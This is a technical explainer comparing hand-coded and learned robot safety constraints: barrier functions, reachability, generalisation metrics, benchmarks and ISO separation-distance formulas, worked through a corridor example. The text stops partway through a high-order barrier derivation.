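# Learned and hand-coded safety constraints for robots: which carry over better to new environments and people, and how to test it

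## Hand-coded and learned safety constraints

A safety constraint is a condition that a robot must keep true while it does its job, such as never touching a person or never tipping over what it carries. A constraint is hand-coded if engineers choose both the form of the rule and its numbers, and learned if they fit it to data such as demonstrations, labelled failures or simulated crashes. Engineers usually tune either kind in one building, on one robot and among one group of people. The robot then works somewhere else, where the floor is slicker, the payload heavier or the people slower to step aside. Testing which kind carries over better is difficult, partly because few robots use purely hand-coded or purely learned constraints.

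### One corridor, two constraints

A hand-coded safety constraint can fit on one line. For example, an engineer might write that a wheeled robot must keep 1 m away from people. If the robot is driving down a corridor at 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still, it brakes as hard as it can when the measured distance falls to 1 m. Rules for much larger machines can be just as simple. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) starts its design of a cruise controller from a drivers' rule of thumb, that the gap to the car in front should be at least "half the speedometer". This means the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second.

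For the learned version, operators drive the robot towards people a few hundred times without incident and log its speed and its distance from them throughout. An algorithm then fits a function of distance and speed that is positive on the logged states and negative outside the region they cover. If operators driving at 2 m/s always began to slow before the robot came within 1.5 m of a person, the fitted boundary at that speed will be near 1.5 m, even though nobody specified that distance.

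Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, proposed a method of this sort for a vehicle with known dynamics, giving a human driver's collision-free trajectories as the practical example. Safe runs contain no accidents, so the unsafe examples must come from elsewhere. According to Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Robey's team drew a region around the expert's states, sampled points along its edge and labelled them unsafe.

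### Failure, and the point of no return

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has happened. In the corridor, that means contact, or a distance of zero. The larger unsafe set contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. Control theorists call it the backward reachable tube.

A robot that can brake at 2 m/s² needs one second and $v^2/(2a) = 4/4 = 1$ m to stop from 2 m/s. If it is moving at that speed toward a person 0.8 m away, it has not touched anyone and a camera would show nothing wrong, but a collision is certain. Full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 0.9 m/s.

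The gap between harm and inevitable harm also appears in messier settings. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, simulated a robot arm lifting a green block from between two red ones, where failure meant a red block falling over. In one failed run, their estimate of the unsafe set flagged the run at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. Their failure detector fired at step 28, when the red blocks were lying down.

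Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) stress in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the unsafe set depends on the robot's dynamics, while the failure set does not. Contact counts as a failure for any robot on any floor. The stopping distance, however, rises from 1 m to 2.25 m if the robot drives at 3 m/s, or to 2 m if a wet floor halves the braking. The robot also needs 2 m if the person walks towards it at 1 m/s during the second it takes to stop. The engineer's "1 m" is therefore right for one combination of speed, braking and bystander movement.

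The 1 m limit is also ambiguous. Here it is the distance at which the robot starts braking. If the engineer meant that the robot should never come within 1 m of anyone, the failure set itself begins at 1 m and the robot has to start braking at 2 m.

### Filter, barrier and value function

Many robots keep the constraint apart from the software that does the task. The nominal controller proposes an action, and a safety filter checks the proposal and replaces it if it would lead to harm. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a common form, in which the filter picks the command closest to the one the controller wanted:

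$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to a safety condition on } u$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the desired command and $u^\star$ is the one the robot executes. If the desired command meets the condition, the robot executes it unchanged. A blunter design, which Nakamura and colleagues use, leaves the nominal controller alone while a safety score stays above a threshold and otherwise hands the robot to a separate safety policy. The threshold can be zero in theory, but they set it at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, explaining that practitioners add such a margin for numerical error and delay. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes, and that a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m during a lag of 0.2 seconds.

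The filter still needs its safety condition, and a control barrier function is one way to get it. This is a function $h$ of the state, positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge. In the simplest version that Ames and colleagues give, the robot must always have a command available that satisfies

$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from danger $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

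For the corridor, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a speed of 2 m/s, a robot 3 m from the person may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 2 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 m it must use the full 2 m/s². Distance alone would not work as $h$, because its rate of change contains the speed but not the brake command. High-order barriers handle that case.

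The stopping term accounts for the limits of the brakes. Ames and colleagues first simulated their cruise controller with no limit on wheel force. It kept the required headway but accelerated and braked beyond the usual comfort limits. They then built a barrier that takes the limits into account. Their lane-keeping barrier has the same squared-speed term as the corridor example, applied to sideways drift with 0.9 m to spare on each side.

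Finding a valid $h$ gets hard when the motion is more complicated. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the unsafe set from the failure set and a model of the robot. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, describe its central object, the value function, as the outcome of a game:

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{w}\ \sup_{u}\ \min_{\tau \in [t,T]}\ \ell\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures the distance to the failure set, and the inner minimum is the smallest distance between now and the horizon $T$. The controller chooses commands $u$ to keep this distance as large as possible, while a disturbance $w$ (a push, a gust, a person stepping the wrong way) acts to reduce it. If $V$ is positive, the robot can avoid the failure set whatever the disturbance does. If $V$ is zero or negative, the state is in the unsafe set.

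With a motionless person and a horizon long enough for the robot to stop, $V$ is $d - v^2/(2a)$, which gives 2 m at a distance of 3 m and −0.2 m at 0.8 m. It equals the barrier function here only because the example is simple. In general, a barrier function covers only part of the region that could be kept safe, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, whereas the value function covers all of it. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) therefore calls the value function the least conservative certificate available.

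The method requires a lot of computation because the standard solver works on a grid over all possible states. Qadri and colleagues needed 200 × 200 × 200 points, or 8 million, for a simple car model described by two coordinates and a heading. Six state variables at the same resolution would take 64 trillion. The method also assumes that the robot knows its state exactly. Paudel and Borquez point out that a filter using noisy estimates may intervene only when the robot can no longer avoid failure.

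### What "learned" can refer to

All of this machinery has separate pieces, and data can supply any of them. In the corridor the possibilities look like this:

| Part | Written by an engineer | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set | Contact, a distance of zero | A classifier trained on images labelled as harm or no harm |
| Unsafe set | Stopping distance worked out from the brakes | A boundary fitted to safe runs or simulated crashes |
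| Parameters of a rule | "Keep 1 m away" | The same rule, with the distance tuned in trials |
| Whole policy | A planner that obeys the rule | A network trained to drive and avoid people at once |

Published systems combine hand-coded and learned parts in different ways. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) let the practitioner specify the failed states by hand and learn only the unsafe set. They reward a simulated agent with 1 for each step without failure and 0 for a failure, so that states from which the agent can survive indefinitely have the highest value. Subtracting a threshold from that value gives a barrier function. Nakamura and colleagues also learn the failure set. For a real arm handling an open bag of sweets, they recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill, and marked the visible failures by hand.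 They used these data to train a classifier for the failure set, a model that predicts what the cameras will show next, and an estimate of the unsafe set. Engineers still designed the switching rule and the equation that connects the learned parts.

The most limited use of data is to tune the numbers in a hand-written rule. The controller's structure stays fixed, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the tuned version then keeps the controller's properties. At the other extreme is a policy trained by plain trial and error, for which they list the intrinsic guarantees as "none". In the block-lifting simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained such a policy with a penalty for toppling the red blocks. It toppled one in 36 per cent of 50 runs, and adding their learned filter reduced the rate to 20 per cent. Both arms of that comparison are learned, so it provides evidence about whether a filter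 helps, but not about whether learned constraints beat hand-written ones.

A comparison therefore has to specify which part differs and keep the others the same. Yang and Sibai come close to this in one test, where they trained one barrier function on states labelled by an inferred constraint and another on the same data with the true labels. They found comparable performance, and the test isolates the effect of learning the labels. In a simulated car experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, a filter given the true position, dynamics and obstacle kept the car safe from 246 of 250 recoverable starting states, and one that learned everything from images did so from 240. The gap is small, but it combines the effects of the learned failure set, the learned dynamics and the use of a camera.

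### What each side expects

A hand-written rule such as "Do not touch people" names the hazard, so it means the same thing in a new corridor. If the rule sets a distance, such as 1 m, anyone can read it and ask where it came from, and an engineer can quickly recompute the stopping distance for a robot with weaker brakes. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) argues for inferring constraints, but grants that explicit ones can be easier to interpret than penalties folded into a cost function. Its objection is that no user can practically program in every constraint a robot should obey. For example, the engineer who wrote "1 m" may never have thought of crutches, a mopped floor or a door that opens outwards.

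Some hazards are hard to write down as rules even when everyone knows about them. Yang and Sibai give tailgating as an example, and Qadri and colleagues mention terrain that would flip an off-road vehicle. An operator who slows down for a person on crutches records that caution in the log without having to define it, and logs from twenty buildings may contain variation that no engineer would have listed.

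Learned constraints may fail in situations their training data doesn't cover. Tan and colleagues warn that unfamiliar inputs can degrade a neural network's performance catastrophically. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution for their filter would give assurance only relative to its training data. When they trained it on data from a car that had only gone straight or turned left, it treated failure as unavoidable whenever escape required a right turn. That error is cautious, but a filter could also mistake unsafe states for safe ones.

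Learned constraints can still have guarantees. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) give conditions under which a barrier function fitted to data is valid. The data must be dense enough, and the function and models smooth enough, that the safety conditions also hold between recorded states. These requirements concern the region the data cover. Yang and Sibai say that training barriers as ordinary neural networks improves scalability but sacrifices correctness guarantees.

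If the corridor floor is wet, braking drops to 1 m/s². If neither system has been updated for this, the robot with the hand-coded rule brakes at 1 m and hits the person at 1.4 m/s. The robot with the learned boundary brakes at 1.5 m and hits the person at 1.0 m/s, which is gentler only because its operators happened to be cautious. If the floor is dry but the speed rises to 3 m/s, the hand-coded rule only needs its braking distance changed to 2.25 m, while the learned boundary has no data at that speed.

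## Stating the claim and choosing the measures

In the corridor, the learned boundary led to a gentler collision on the wet floor, while the hand-coded rule was easier to correct for a higher speed. Someone who says that learned constraints "generalise better" may mean either kind of advantage, or one of at least two others, and the same results can support the claim in one sense and refute it in another.

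### Four versions of the claim

Write $r_L$ for the violation rate with the learned constraint and $r_H$ for the rate with the hand-coded one. A superscript shows where the trials took place: "home" means the conditions that engineers used for training or tuning, and "new" means conditions they kept out of both. The plainest version of the claim is that the robot with the learned constraint does harm less often under the new conditions:

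$$r_L^{\text{new}} < r_H^{\text{new}}$$

A hospital choosing between two robots for its own corridors needs this comparison and perhaps no other.

Researchers often mean something else, namely that the learned constraint loses less when conditions change. For either constraint $k$, the loss is the generalisation gap $g_k$, and the claim is that the learned constraint has the smaller one:

$$g_k = r_k^{\text{new}} - r_k^{\text{home}}, \qquad g_L < g_H$$

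The difference of the gaps, $D = g_L - g_H$, can be rearranged as

$$D = (r_L^{\text{new}} - r_H^{\text{new}}) - (r_L^{\text{home}} - r_H^{\text{home}})$$

so it depends as much on who was ahead at home as on who is ahead away.

A company that deploys one robot at many sites may care more about the worst site than the average. Over a set $E$ of new sites, the claim becomes

$$\max_{e \in E} r_L^{e} < \max_{e \in E} r_H^{e}$$

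The claim can also be about labour. Let $r_k^e(w)$ be the violation rate at site $e$ after $w$ hours of work there, and let $r^\ast$ be the highest rate the operator will accept. The average work needed per site is

$$W_k = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \min\{\,w : r_k^{e}(w) \le r^\ast\,\}, \qquad \text{with the claim } W_L < W_H$$

The hours of adaptation work might go into measuring the brakes and changing a number for a hand-coded rule, or into collecting new demonstrations and refitting for a learned one.

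Suppose the learned constraint is violated in 2% of trials in the original setting and 9% in new settings, while the hand-coded rule is violated in 5% and 6%. The learned constraint's violation rate is then 3 points lower than the rule's in the original setting and 3 points higher in new ones. The gaps between settings are 7 points for the learned constraint and 1 point for the rule, so $D$ is 6 points. If the learned constraint's rate had risen to only 4% in new settings, its gap would still have been twice the rule's, but it would have been safer in both settings. A second rule that is violated in 30% of trials everywhere has no gap, but it is the least safe of the three.

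Now suppose the 9% is an average over three buildings with rates of 3%, 4% and 20%, while the rule has rates of 5%, 6% and 7%. The learned constraint is safer in two of the three buildings, but its worst rate is nearly three times the rule's. If the target is 5%, the learned constraint needs work in one building and the rule needs work in two. If the learned constraint needs two hours of new demonstrations and the rule needs four hours of retuning per building, the average times over the three buildings are 40 minutes for the learned constraint and 2 hours 40 minutes for the rule. The learned constraint does worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth.

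Real results also show that the system with the smallest drop in performance may not perform best in new conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured a "safety generalization gap" in simulated diabetes treatment. It trained eight algorithms on one patient per group, tested them on others, and recorded how much of the time blood glucose stayed in the healthy range. On the new patients, that share fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven algorithms. It rose by 2 points for the eighth, but that algorithm kept patients in range only 39% of the time, compared with at least 74% for every other algorithm. The algorithm that did best on unseen patients had the second-largest loss. For reasons like these, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends using the gap alongside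 test performance, not in place of it. The gap can help to choose between systems with similar test performance, or help a user who mainly needs assurance that a system will behave in new conditions as it did in training.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) provides a robot example, comparing learned safety filters trained on one simulated two-armed robot with learned filters trained on four. On familiar robots, the single-robot filters had slightly fewer collisions than the four-robot filters (37.6% against 39.8%). On unfamiliar robots, they had more (54.4% against 49.8%). Results varied too much between training runs for either difference to be reliable. On average, the four-robot filters cut collisions on unfamiliar robots from 64.1% to 49.8%, but on one of those robots, the Piper, they raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%.

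The work of adapting a constraint to a new environment is harder to measure, but we can instead measure what a robot loses if nobody does that work. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) compares one filter, trained for a simulated car on 27 racing circuits, with filters rebuilt for each of 11 test tracks. The car never left the track with either kind of filter. The shared filter intervened 0.1 percentage points more often and the car ran 0.09 m/s slower, so rebuilding would have gained almost nothing.

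The safety requirement may also change from site to site. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, observe that most filters then need redesign or retraining, and propose one that accepts the new requirement as a sentence. *AnySafe* (2025) uses an image. Given an image of a failure region between two others, its filter recognised the new unsafe set, while three fixed filters missed it. Providing a sentence or an image on site takes almost no work, but a fair account of the total work would include the training that made that input sufficient.

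### What counts as a violation

All four versions depend on $r$, and $r$ depends on what the testers count as a violation. That definition has to come from outside both constraints. If testers count every approach within 1 m as a violation, a rule tuned to keep that distance has an advantage over a boundary fitted to operators who were only trying to avoid contact. In the CrossSafe experiments, the filters learned from overlaps between spheres around the robot and a box around the obstacle. The researchers scored the filters on physical contact, because these shapes can overlap without the robot touching the obstacle.

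The definition of a violation also has to stay the same in the original and new environments. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written directions through buildings, examines how simulator settings and definitions of collision change the measured contact. Trial length also affects the violation rate. If a robot has a constant 0.5% chance of hitting someone in each minute, the rate is 2% for four-minute trials and 4.9% for ten-minute trials. If longer corridors in the new building extended trials from four minutes to ten, the rate would rise by almost 3 points even if the constraint worked equally well in both places.

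Some researchers replace the yes-or-no count with a budget. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) require only that the average cost per episode stay below a limit. A budget suits gearbox wear better than contact with people, where the limit is zero or close to it. The paper's method exceeded the limit mostly when the limit was near zero.

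A violation rate also treats a brush and a blow alike. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, therefore add a severity score. For a requirement with a threshold $\tau$ and a level $s$ that is clearly severe, a measured value $x$ above the threshold scores

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{x - \tau}{s - \tau}\right)$$

and a value within the threshold scores zero. With a threshold of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1. Each run receives the score of its worst violation. A constraint that fails slightly more often in a new building, but only by small margins, may be the better one to have there.

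### Robots that do nothing

A robot can appear safe because it does very little. One that never leaves its charging dock has a violation rate of zero in every building, so its gap is also zero. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme version of this in simulated household tasks. It tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Before any training on the tasks, the models looked safe in 78–83% of runs. But in many of those runs, the robot never touched the objects it was supposed to handle. When it did, it broke a safety requirement 30–54% of the time.

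Including runs in which the robot never engaged can distort a comparison, as the results for the model π0.5 show. Before additional training, it engaged in 41% of runs and committed violations in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% and committed violations in 21% of those, or about 18% of all runs. The violation rate fell by only 4 points across all runs, but by more than half among runs in which the robot engaged. The rate among engaged runs can also mislead, because a robot that engages only with easy scenes will score well on it. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the share of all runs that were both successful and safe, which rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model.

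Measuring only task success can also hide unsafe behavior. Fan and colleagues found that fifteen models with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still broke a safety requirement in 18–28% of runs. They report the success-but-unsafe rate, which is the share of all runs in which the robot finished the task but did harm along the way. If the learned constraint has the lower violation rate in a new building, the next step is to check whether it also has the lower success rate.

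Intervention rate, the share of time steps at which the filter overrides the nominal controller, also measures how much the filter interferes. It cannot replace task success, because a few badly chosen overrides can ruin a task. Tabbara and colleagues also built a version of their CrossSafe filter on a different vision model. On familiar robots, it intervened at only 5% of steps, less than any other version, but it cut task success from 32% to 17%.

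Frequent intervention does not guarantee safety either. Sahin and colleagues deliberately gave their filter wrong friction coefficients, which measure how well the tyres grip. The filter that assumed the least grip overrode the controller at 92% of steps. Filters that set the coefficient 0.3 too low still let the car leave the track in roughly 90% of runs, because braking and steering commands suited to a slippery road can be wrong for a grippy one. Filters that set it 0.3 too high let the car leave the track about as often.

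### Validity and coverage

Violation rate, success and intervention rate describe what happened on the routes the robot took. The boundary itself can also be measured by its validity, which is the extent to which it holds, and its coverage, which is how much of the safe space it lets the robot use.

Tan and colleagues compute both for a barrier function $h$ by sampling states $x$. A state passes the validity check if it meets two conditions:

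$$x \text{ has failed} \Rightarrow h(x) < 0, \qquad h(x) \ge 0 \Rightarrow \max_u h(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows $x$ under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the experiments. The first condition forbids calling a failed state safe. The second requires every state called safe to have some command that keeps $h$ from falling by more than a tenth in one step. Validity is the share of sampled states that pass, and coverage is the share with $h(x) \ge 0$. A function that is negative everywhere passes at every state but calls none of them safe, so validity has to be reported with coverage. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the plain neural network had a validity of 0.48 and a coverage of 0.77. Limiting the range of the network's output raised validity to 0.75 but lowered coverage to 0.48.

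Only the second condition contains $f$, the robot's dynamics. A change of floor or brakes can therefore invalidate an existing barrier function, so testers have to check it again with the new dynamics.

In a simpler version for the corridor, a robot moves at 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and we consider only distances up to 4 m. The robot needs 1 m to stop on the dry floor and 2 m on the wet one. Validity here is the share of permitted distances from which the robot can still stop, and coverage is the share of stoppable distances that the boundary permits.

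| Boundary | Validity, dry | Coverage, dry | Validity, wet | Coverage, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, 1 m | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Learned, 1.5 m | 100% | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| Hand-coded, 3 m | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |

The 3 m rule is the only one that holds on both floors, but it also forbids two thirds of the safe distances on the home floor. Any constraint will carry over if it is cautious enough. A fair test therefore gives the two constraints similar coverage on the home floor before comparing their validity on the new one.

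Validity weighs all sampled states equally, but a robot visits some states more often than others, so validity is different from a violation rate. A boundary that is wrong only in doorways may be valid at 95% of states and still fail every day because the robot often passes through doorways.

Hazards described in words need a different pair of measures, recall and precision. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) tests a model that selects which of 93 safety rules apply to an unfamiliar task and scene. The paper's main safety measure is recall, the share of applicable rules that the model selects, because a missed rule may leave a hazard unaddressed. Selecting all 93 rules every time would give perfect recall, so the evaluation also needs precision, the share of selected rules that apply. Lower precision means that more of the rules given to the planner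 are irrelevant.

### What can change

"New conditions" may refer to the layout, the objects, their appearance, the surface, the robot's dynamics, the task, the people or the wording of instructions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) organises many of these in a scheme called STAR-Gen. The scheme starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and makes one change at a time. A change is visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently.

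A differently coloured plate is a visual change, asking for "the orange object" is a semantic change, and a slicker surface that looks the same is a behavioural change. Many changes belong to more than one category. For example, a new robot arm is both visual and behavioural, and replacing the carrot with a courgette is all three. The three categories allow seven combinations, which Gao and colleagues divide into 22 narrower axes.

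The categories have some predictive value. When Gao and colleagues compared a handful of models, scores on different visual axes had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.02 for axes from different categories. A robot that copes with a new plate colour will probably cope with a new tablecloth, but this doesn't help predict whether it will cope with a slippery tablecloth. Even within the semantic category, scores on one axis did not predict scores on another.

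STAR-Gen was built to evaluate whether robots finish tasks, and it omits much that matters for safety. In the first of its two case studies, a trial ends when the robot succeeds, runs out of time or reaches a dangerous state. Only success counts in the score, so a robot that stalls gets the same score as one that throws a knife. The definition of a behavioural change has a similar limitation, because it treats anyone who completes the task as an "expert". If a robot can reach the end of a wet corridor at its usual speed, the wet floor need not count as a behavioural change, even though it doubles the stopping distance.

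The largest omission is people. The human affordances axis covers requests such as "hand me something I can use to clean up this mess", but no axis covers a bystander who walks faster, stops without warning or wants more room. SafeVLA-Bench has the same gap because its simulated scenes contain no people.

Rare hazards are also missing. The first case study used five trials per condition, and a hazard that occurs once in 200 runs has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in five. Some hazards also depend on facts that a camera can't show. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of cutting a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

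For safety it is more useful to sort changes by what they do to the failure set and the unsafe set:

| What changes | Example | Nearest STAR-Gen axis | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A blind corner | Interacting scene | Walls move the failure set; people appear later |
| Objects | A trolley of glassware | New object | Failure set gains breakages |
| Appearance | Dim lighting | Image augmentations | Neither set moves, but the robot may misjudge where it is |
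| Surface | A wet floor | Hidden scene | Unsafe set grows |
| Robot dynamics | Weaker brakes | Robot embodiment | Unsafe set grows |
| Task | Carrying soup, not linen | Action verbs or new object | Failure set gains spills |
| People | A child who runs | None | Unsafe set grows |
| Wording | "Keep clear of" for "don't touch" | Language rephrase | Failure set moves if the meaning differs |

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) treats the transfer of capability separately from the transfer of safety. It predicts that semantic priorities, such as avoiding humans, will carry over to a different robot better than physical limits will.

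If the failure set changes between the original and new settings, a generalisation gap is hard to interpret because the two failure rates count different harms. Peng and colleagues avoid this by keeping each task's safety requirement fixed while they change the target's appearance, the instruction, the object's location or the background, one at a time. Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to explain, but real sites change several things at once. Sahin and colleagues tested new tracks and new levels of grip separately and then together, and found that the combination caused no violations as long as the filter had access to the grip level.

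### New draws and changed distributions

"New" can also mean either a new sample from the training distribution or a sample from a different distribution. Suppose a team picks twenty corridors at random from the same group of hospitals, trains a constraint in fifteen of them, and tests it in the other five. All twenty come from the same distribution, so the test shows whether the constraint has overfitted to the fifteen training corridors. A warehouse comes from a different distribution, and success in the five test corridors gives little reason to expect success there.

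Published tests can combine familiar and new conditions. Sahin and colleagues trained on racing circuits and tested on the loops of a skidpad, a different family of tracks, but every grip level in the test lay within the training range. Their result is therefore evidence about transfer to a new family of layouts at familiar grip levels. In the CrossSafe experiments, four of the five robots have six joints per arm and the Franka has seven. When the researchers held out the Franka, the filter was trained only on six-joint arms, and it cut the Franka's collisions only from 66.0% to 60.4%.

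Kwon, Lamp and Feng call their unseen patients "out-of-distribution", although those patients come from the same simulated groups as the training patients. The label is still reasonable, because the algorithms trained on only one patient per group and almost any other patient would have been unusual compared with the training data. Similarly, a second operator, even one in the same building, would be out-of-distribution for a constraint learned from one careful operator in one corridor.

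## Writing the rules by hand and moving them to a new site

We learn little from comparing learned constraints with a poor hand-coded rule. "Brake at 1 m" is easy to beat because it doesn't account for the robot's speed, its brakes or the person's movement. A careful engineer would name the hazard, pick quantities that the robot can measure, choose the form of the rule, set its constants and check that the robot can brake hard enough to follow it. Some of these choices carry over to a new site better than others.

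### The hazard and the quantities

Contact with a person is harmful in any building, so the hazard named in the rule usually still applies at the new site. How harmful it is depends on what the robot carries. ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robot cells (ISO, 2025), contrasts a small but dangerous hot metal bolt with a large but harmless box of paper tissues. If the corridor robot switches from carrying linen to carrying hot soup, it should still avoid contact, but that rule alone is no longer enough.

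A rule that uses only distance and closing speed is enough on a level floor, but on a ramp it doesn't account for the difference in stopping distance between going up and going down. If the ramp drops 1 m in every 20, gravity reduces the corridor robot's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s² on the way down and increases it by the same amount on the way up. From 2 m/s, the robot then needs about 1.3 m to stop going down and 0.8 m going up.

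Bhave and Khound (2026) ran into this problem with a simulated aircraft in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*. When the aircraft approaches an obstacle from above, it can brake with its thrust, but from below it can only cut the thrust and let gravity slow it. The aircraft flew into obstacles when its barrier function left out the obstacle's direction. Bhave and Khound had trained that function on data, but they chose its inputs themselves, as someone writing a rule by hand would.

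### The protective separation distance

Industrial robots have a standard form for the rule. Under "speed and separation monitoring", a robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so it can work without a fence. ISO (2016) set out the method in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give its formula for the smallest permitted distance between person and robot:

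$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while it brakes. $C$ is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If both speeds are constant until the robot brakes, and it brakes evenly, the formula reduces to the version in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*:

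$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the reaction time and $T_s$ is the stopping time. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.3 s and 0.3 m for the last three terms together, the distance is 1.19 m. The other two rows below each change one number.

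| Situation | Person moves | Robot moves while reacting | Robot moves while braking | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
| Stopping time of 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 1.82 m |
| Person at 2.5 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.55 m |

The slower stop adds 0.63 m, of which 0.48 m is the extra ground the person covers. If the engineer copies "1.19 m" to the new site, the robot touches the person in both changed situations, because the robot and the person together cover 1.52 m in one and 1.25 m in the other before the robot stops. The rule gives the right distance each time if the engineer copies the formula and measures the constants again.

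In February 2025, ISO published a second edition of ISO 10218-2, which includes most of the requirements of TS 15066 and has a binding annex for the separation distance formula. ISO still lists TS 15066 as published but marked it for revision in June 2025. The new edition doesn't apply to service robots that the public can approach, to healthcare or to homes, and it leaves out hazards that arise when a robot arm rides on a mobile platform. ISO notes that the principles of TS 15066 can be useful elsewhere, but an engineer who uses the formula for a robot in a hospital corridor has to justify the constants independently.

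The person's speed is the clearest example. Engineers who cannot monitor it assume 1.6 m/s at separations above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below that (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). The ISO 10218 series assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. A running child breaks that assumption, and the robot's records would not show it.

Reaction time depends on the software as well as the hardware. Bricher and Müller measured it for several vision models by having the robot controller flash a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. They ran each model for 300 seconds and looked for the longest delay, which occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture. A new vision model or a slower computer therefore changes the separation distance the robot needs, even if the robot itself stays the same.

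Some machines have no single stopping time to measure. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a similar formula to set how far in front of a humanoid to place a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it. According to the paper, the humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The distance can therefore only be a bound based on the worst stops measured.

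Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and found that the new one requires the firm that installs a robot cell to document response times and stopping distances. It also requires checksums on safety settings so that changes can be detected. People at the next site can look up the old constants in these records, but somebody still has to measure the current values.

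### High-order barriers and their gain

The separation formula gives a distance, but a safety filter needs a condition on the robot's next command. A high-order barrier gets from one to the other by applying the barrier condition twice, which brings in the brake command. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, work through the method for an object moving towards a wall. They start from a distance-based function $h$, define a second function and apply the usual condition to that:

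$$h_2 = \dot h + \gamma_1 h, \qquad \dot h_2 \ge -\gamma_2 h_2$$

Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\ddot h \ \ge\ -(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\,\dot h - \gamma_1\gamma_2\, h$$

In the corridor, with a person standing still, $h$ is the distance $d$, $\dot h$ is $-v$ and $\ddot h$ is the braking $b$. The robot must therefore satisfy

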